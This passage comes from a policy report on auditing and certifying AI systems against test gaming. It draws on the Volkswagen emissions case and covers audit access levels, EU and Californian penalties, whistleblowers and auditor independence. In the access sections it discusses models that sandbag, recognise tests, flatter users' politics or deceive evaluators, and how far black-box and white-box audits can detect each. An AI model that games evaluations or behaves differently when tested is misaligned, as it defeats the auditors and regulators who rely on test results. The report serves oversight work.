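| Level | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safety practice | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
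| 2 | Negligence; cherry-picked results | Long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

They describe level 1 as the peak of current practice, recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and consider the top two levels not yet feasible. Today's auditors can therefore catch carelessness but mostly have to trust that a developer is honest.

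Catching careless developers is still very useful. In the example at the start of this section, if half of the 200 non-compliant developers game the test, it stops 90 of the 100 that don't game it and five of the 100 that do. Volkswagen's long cover-up also supports the point about cost, and the company could be prosecuted for fraud only because there was a test to cheat on.

But the Volkswagen case also shows that a certificate can mislead, since hundreds of thousands of Americans bought cars with valid certificates and illegal emissions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) warns policymakers against a similar "false sense of security". It argues that evaluations can establish that a model has at least a certain ability but cannot show that a risk is absent. A certifier therefore learns much more when a model completes a dangerous task without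 cheating than when it fails.

Some critics go further and argue that tests will stop working altogether for systems far more capable than people, so improving the tests only creates false confidence. Kovařík and colleagues discuss this view and reply that the evidence for it is far from conclusive. That is a fair reply for research, but a certifier has to decide whether to approve a system before the question is settled.

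Whether a weak certificate does more good than harm depends partly on how much it increases people's reliance on the models that pass. Suppose, in the same example, that only developers who pass may sell their models, and that the harm from each non-compliant model is proportional to how much people rely on it. The test reduces the number of non-compliant models on the market from 200 to 105. If the certificate makes people rely on each model twice as much, total harm is slightly higher than with no test, because 105 × 2 is more than 200. If nobody gamed the test, only 20 non-compliant models would get through, and reliance would have to rise tenfold to cancel the benefit. This calculation leaves out the benefits of compliant models and any improvements that developers make in order to pass, so it probably understates the case for testing. It still shows that a test can be worth running even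 if issuing a confident certificate based on it would do more harm than good.

The UK's AI Security Institute took roughly this position in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before it adopted its present name in February 2025. It called the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe, but considered them a critical part of encouraging developers to do their best on safety. The methods have improved since then, but the conditions for using them have not always improved. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers get days instead of weeks, and that researchers often share a single access point with usage limits.

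A certifier under those conditions can still publish something useful by claiming less. Brundage and colleagues give a model sentence for a level 1 audit, in which the auditor reports that they had three weeks and ordinary interface access, and found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This shows a buyer how little the auditor could check, which a "certified safe" label would not. The certificate should also state that the audit could not have detected deliberate concealment, since few buyers would know that.

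## Access, market surveillance and penalties

A certifier who can't rely on a test score can ask for other evidence as well. Regulators can check products after they go on sale, demand records, question staff and fine companies that cheat. Each of these powers makes gaming easier to detect or more expensive. Car regulators had some of them before the Volkswagen case and gained more after it.

### What changed for cars

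Within days of accusing Volkswagen in September 2015, the EPA told manufacturers that it might test any car for defeat devices under any conditions that drivers could reasonably expect to meet. The published test cycle stayed in place, but a car that cheated by recognising it could now be caught in the additional tests.

Since September 2017, new car models have had to pass a test on public roads to be approved in the EU, using portable analysers much like those the West Virginia researchers used. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory NOx limit on the road, but the EU later tightened this allowance. Since September 2020, national authorities have also had to check cars already on the market, with at least one test for every 40,000 vehicles newly registered the year before. The European Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

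Volkswagen agreed in 2016 to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States, mostly on buying back cars and compensating owners. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges and pay another $4.3 billion in penalties. The total is up to about $32,000 for each affected car in the United States. US courts also sent two employees to prison.

Ferrara thinks AI regulation could borrow four parts of this system: comparing laboratory and road results as a condition of compliance, road checks that carry consequences, the right of third parties to bring cases, and strict liability for built-in devices, which means the regulator need not prove intent. Existing AI frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, don't list a gap between test and use among the failures they regulate.

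### Where the comparison fails

A car mostly stays the same after it leaves the factory, but a provider can change an AI system's instructions, filters or routing every week. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. They also warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's safest product while the company runs riskier versions, such as internal research models or special versions for large customers. A yearly check of one product would miss most of these changes and riskier versions.

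The other difference is harder to fix. NOx is a physical quantity, so two laboratories with good instruments should get nearly the same figure for the same drive, whereas a refusal rate depends on who wrote the requests and who graded the answers. Watermark robustness has the same problem, because a provider could report either a robust or a fragile watermark depending on which edits it tried. In a very small trial reported in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025), detectors found the mark in 9 of 10 original text and audio samples but only 1 of 20 that the researchers had paraphrased, summarised, sped up or overlaid with noise. For images and video, they found it in all 10 originals and 19 of 20 altered samples.

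Leaving such details out of a statute is normal. The US Clean Air Act, for example, requires the EPA to set pollution limits. Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody has yet set equivalent standards for watermarks. They propose a minimum detection rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate on a named set of tests, with an accredited auditor checking the result.

A regulator could also borrow the allowance used in Europe's on-road emissions tests. A certificate would state how much worse a model may perform for customers than in the test, and an auditor would check this using ordinary customer accounts. This wouldn't settle which requests or edits to test with, but it would make an unexplained gap a breach in itself.

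### What each kind of access can reveal

Most outside auditors of AI models have had black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this is the minimum for an informative audit, that it works on any kind of model, and that its results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. Gaming removes that guarantee, which holds only if the provider serves the auditor the same system as everyone else and the model doesn't treat the auditor's questions differently.

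*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for going further. A finite number of queries can show that a failure exists, but can't rule one out without extra assumptions. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The paper therefore calls for auditors to have white-box access, which lets them inspect the model's weights and internal values and fine-tune it. It also calls for "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests.

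In one of their examples, an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users by changing its answers to suit their politics. An auditor who can only query the model has to collect examples and look for a pattern. Access to the weights lets the auditor check whether the model's internal values distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If they don't, the model can hardly be adjusting its answers to that difference.

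The forms of gaming described in earlier sections need different kinds of access:

| Access | What it can reveal | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Scores that fall on new questions; special treatment of auditors, if the auditor also uses ordinary accounts | The cause of a gap; hidden abilities |
| Weights, with fine-tuning | Sandbagging; internal signs that a model recognises tests | Whether customers get the same model |
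| Training and test records | Training on test items or imitations of them; unreported versions and attempts; watermark settings and cutoffs | Anything left out of the records |
| Staff interviews and messages | Intent; decisions that nobody wrote down in a report | Coordinated lying; gaming that no employee knows about |

An auditor with white-box access still needs black-box access, because the weights under study may not be the ones customers use. Somebody has to query the public service and compare its outputs with those of the audited weights. Training and test records are probably the most useful thing to add first for detecting deliberate gaming. A log of every evaluation run would show how many versions a developer tried, which interpretability research could not recover from the final model.

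Records and interviews are little help when a model has learned to recognise tests without its developer intending it, because there may be no decision to find. Being able to fine-tune the model and inspect its internal values matters most in these cases.

Brundage and colleagues turned these ideas into a plan in January 2026. At their lowest level of audit, the auditor can query several versions of the model and switch the safety filters on and off. At the second level, the auditor also gets samples of training and testing logs, records of the company's computing use, and interviews with staff in several departments. The auditor reruns some of the company's own evaluations and uses statistical tests to check that the audited model is the deployed one. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst, as financial auditors do.

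They expected the second level to be feasible by the middle of 2026 and the third, with full access to weights and training data, possibly by early 2027. Practice seems to be behind that schedule. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* described safety claims as still relying "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. That description leaves out government testing, but government testers without legal powers also depend on companies for access.

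### What the law forbids

Car laws in the United States and the EU ban defeat devices by name. None of the main AI laws has an equivalent ban on gaming a test, so regulators would have to rely on requirements to meet a standard or on rules against misleading people.

The EU's AI Act regulates specific uses of AI separately from general-purpose models. For high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements, before it sells the system. For most of these uses, the provider does the assessment itself. Some biometric systems, and products such as medical devices that already need outside assessment, are the main cases that involve a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a national government. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned and documented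 the change in the first one. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

General-purpose models need no approval before release. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, document their adversarial testing and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself through an interface or with the source code, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The voluntary code that accompanies these duties comes closest to addressing gaming, but it covers gaming by the model rather than by the developer. Its signatories promise to use methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, for example by sandbagging.

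The Act's fines depend on the breach, and for large companies the higher of the two figures applies:

| Rules | What a developer that games would breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50 (marking AI output) | The duty to mark output effectively | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| General-purpose models | The duty to evaluate properly, or to give the Commission accurate information and access | €15 million or 3% |
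| Other replies to national authorities and notified bodies | The ban on incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |
| California's SB 53 | The ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most capable models. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which roughly means the risk of events that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a safety framework and may not mislead anyone about whether they follow it. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer would probably break this law by knowingly publishing the results of a gamed bioweapons test as evidence of safety, but not by gaming a test of ordinary fraud or a chatbot leaderboard.

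SB 53 grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Whether the law includes enough verification is disputed. It is narrower than its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, and the law firm ZwillGen notes that it dropped that bill's annual third-party audits. According to FPF's *California's SB 53*, the final version also removed the attorney general's power to make detailed rules. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must wait for press reports, tips or the attorney general's suspicions.

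Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) view the law more favourably in *Trust but Verify*. They see it mainly as a way to generate evidence for later rules, and they report that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. But they also think California must strengthen its system for evaluating models. The two views are compatible, because a law can produce useful disclosures from honest developers while doing little to expose dishonest ones.

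Federal testing in the United States is voluntary. A presidential order asks companies to share previews of powerful models before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House completed the testing framework on 3 August 2026. The framework covers models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026), but officials did not disclose the document or the metrics (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). It was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

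Keeping the rules secret doesn't make tests harder to train on, as keeping the questions secret does, and it prevents outsiders from telling whether the framework forbids submitting a special version. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests by agreement with developers and has no statutory power to demand a model. In both the UK and the United States, a developer that deceived the testers would face only general law. In the United States, knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime even when the statement was voluntary.

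General rules against misleading people can be hard to apply to gaming, because a gamed score is usually accurate. If a developer tests 27 versions and reports only the best score, every figure it gives the authorities may be true. A regulator would have to argue that leaving out the other 26 was misleading. For general-purpose models in the EU, it would also have to show intent or negligence before imposing a fine.

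An express rule would make the regulator's job easier. It could require developers to declare every known difference between the tested system and the one customers get, and treat an undeclared difference as a breach, whatever the reason. It would be harsh to apply that to differences the developer couldn't have known about. For gaming that a model learned without the developer intending it, a duty to look for it and report the result seems fairer.

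### When gaming pays

A developer that cares only about money will game a test if

G > p × F

where G is what it gains from gaming, p is the chance that the authorities catch and punish it, and F is the penalty.

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €10 billion gives customers a much weaker watermark than the one it tested, and gains €40 million by keeping customers who would otherwise leave. The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is 3% of turnover, which here is €300 million. Gaming the test therefore pays if the chance of punishment is below 40/300, or about 13%. At a 10% chance, the expected fine is €30 million and the developer gains €10 million on average, while at 20% it loses €20 million on average.

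Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. If the developer expected a fine of €100 million, gaming would remain profitable until the chance of punishment reached 40%. Under SB 53, a gain of $40 million would be 40 times the penalty for a single violation, so gaming would be profitable even if the state were certain to find out. Californian fines alone therefore can't deter a large developer unless a court counts many separate violations.

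The formula leaves out some consequences that may matter more than fines. A developer caught cheating could lose customers, face private lawsuits or have to withdraw its main product. Fear of prison can also deter employees who wouldn't pay a company's fine themselves. But penalties often come late, which weakens deterrence. Volkswagen sold its cars for years before it paid any penalty, and an AI developer may have replaced a model twice before an investigation ends.

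Past penalties also shape what companies expect. In 1998, seven makers of heavy diesel engines settled US claims that they had fitted defeat devices to about 1.3 million engines. The civil penalty was $83.4 million, or about $64 per engine, although the companies also had to spend much more on cleaner engines and other projects. Eight years later, Volkswagen's engineers designed their own defeat device. They can't have found the threat of penalties overwhelming, though nobody can show that a larger fine would have stopped them.

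### Whistleblowers

Raising p, the chance of detection, is often easier than raising F, the fine, and employees who report gaming can raise p a great deal. Deliberate gaming normally takes several people, any of whom may talk. If 20 people know about a scheme and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%. With a further 10% chance that an outside test exposes the scheme, the total chance of detection is about 40%. In the watermark example, that would raise the expected fine at the maximum rate from €30 million to about €120 million. The true figure could be much lower, because employees share a boss and a culture, so their decisions to report aren't independent.

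The Volkswagen case supports the general point, since regulators learned the cause of the gap from an employee and not from the road tests.

SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. An engineer who sets a watermark detector's threshold would probably fall outside this group. Californian law also protects employees in other roles who report illegal conduct, but gaming a benchmark may not be illegal. The EU's protection is broader, since it covers contractors and former staff as well as employees and extends to breaches of the AI Act.

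*Certified Safe* lists stronger whistleblower protection as one of the conditions for approval regulation to succeed, partly because a company could otherwise use an unapproved model internally without outsiders knowing. At their highest level of audit, Brundage and colleagues would also pay bounties to people who reveal undisclosed computing. Bounties could attract false reports, but auditors at that level would have records to check them against. Whistleblowers can't report gaming that a model learned by itself if nobody at the company has noticed it.

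### Who pays the auditor

An auditor has a reason to be lenient if its client can replace it. A recent standard for AI evaluators bans tying fees to results, but that doesn't remove the reason, because the auditor still wants to be rehired.

The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories chose and paid their own auditors as usual, while others were randomly assigned auditors who received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced spot checks. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Pollution readings are also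 easier to spot-check than judgements about a model's safety.

Proposals for AI differ on whether the company being certified should pay for its own assessment. Nemecek and colleagues would let the company pay an accredited laboratory, as in the US programme for testing cryptographic modules, where the government's standards agency validates the laboratory's results. Brundage and colleagues want to move away from payment by the audited company before the industry grows, and would require this change at their third level. Payment by the vendor probably works better for cryptographic modules than it would for AI safety, because the modules are tested against a detailed standard that leaves the laboratory less room to be generous. It could also suit watermark checks once somebody has set the thresholds.

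Other rules can help in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit, that staff wait before moving between an auditor and a developer, and that contracts follow standard terms so that companies can't seek out a lenient auditor. They also want a non-profit body to audit the auditors, with the government giving final approval to its standards. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees raises concern. There are so few leading AI developers that many specialist auditors would rely on one client for more than that. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding, which could remove the direct link between a developer and its assessor.

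Public money doesn't guarantee independence either. The US government's testing body is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a division of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. These reports don't show that anyone altered a result, but outsiders can't check results that the centre doesn't publish.

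### Developers' objections

Developers have good reasons to be careful about access. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without any safeguards, and training methods are valuable trade secrets. Each additional auditor increases the risk of a leak.

These risks are greatest when weights leave the developer's servers, but an audit doesn't require that. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces that let auditors run white-box tests without copying the weights. An auditor could also develop tests on a mock model and submit them for the developer to run on the real one, although the developer could then see the tests. For full access, auditors could work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites, under confidentiality agreements with real penalties. Casper and colleagues also point out that developers already accept a similar risk from employees,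 whom competitors regularly try to hire. But auditors add to that risk, and one who works for several developers could carry ideas between them.

Technology that keeps a developer's model and an evaluator's tests private from the other party is still young. Brundage and colleagues report a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that did this with secure hardware, though only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Security is therefore a serious argument against handing over weights today, but a much weaker one against providing interviews, evaluation logs or a list of the versions tested, since none of these would let a thief run the model.

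Cost is the least persuasive objection from the largest companies. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training a leading model at over $100 million in 2024, so an audit at Brundage and colleagues' second level, at $1 million or a little more, would add about 1% to that cost. Delay may cost a developer more than the audit, since a few months is a long time in this market. Auditors could shorten the delay by checking records during training instead of starting when the model is finished.

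Smaller developers have a better case, because a $1 million audit could exceed the whole budget of a group that gives its model away. Nemecek and colleagues suggest that whoever deploys a system for a sensitive use, such as in elections or education, should pay for its watermark audit instead of the developer who released the weights. The party earning money from that use would then bear the cost, but it may have no access to the training records, so the developer would still need to keep them and show them to the auditor.
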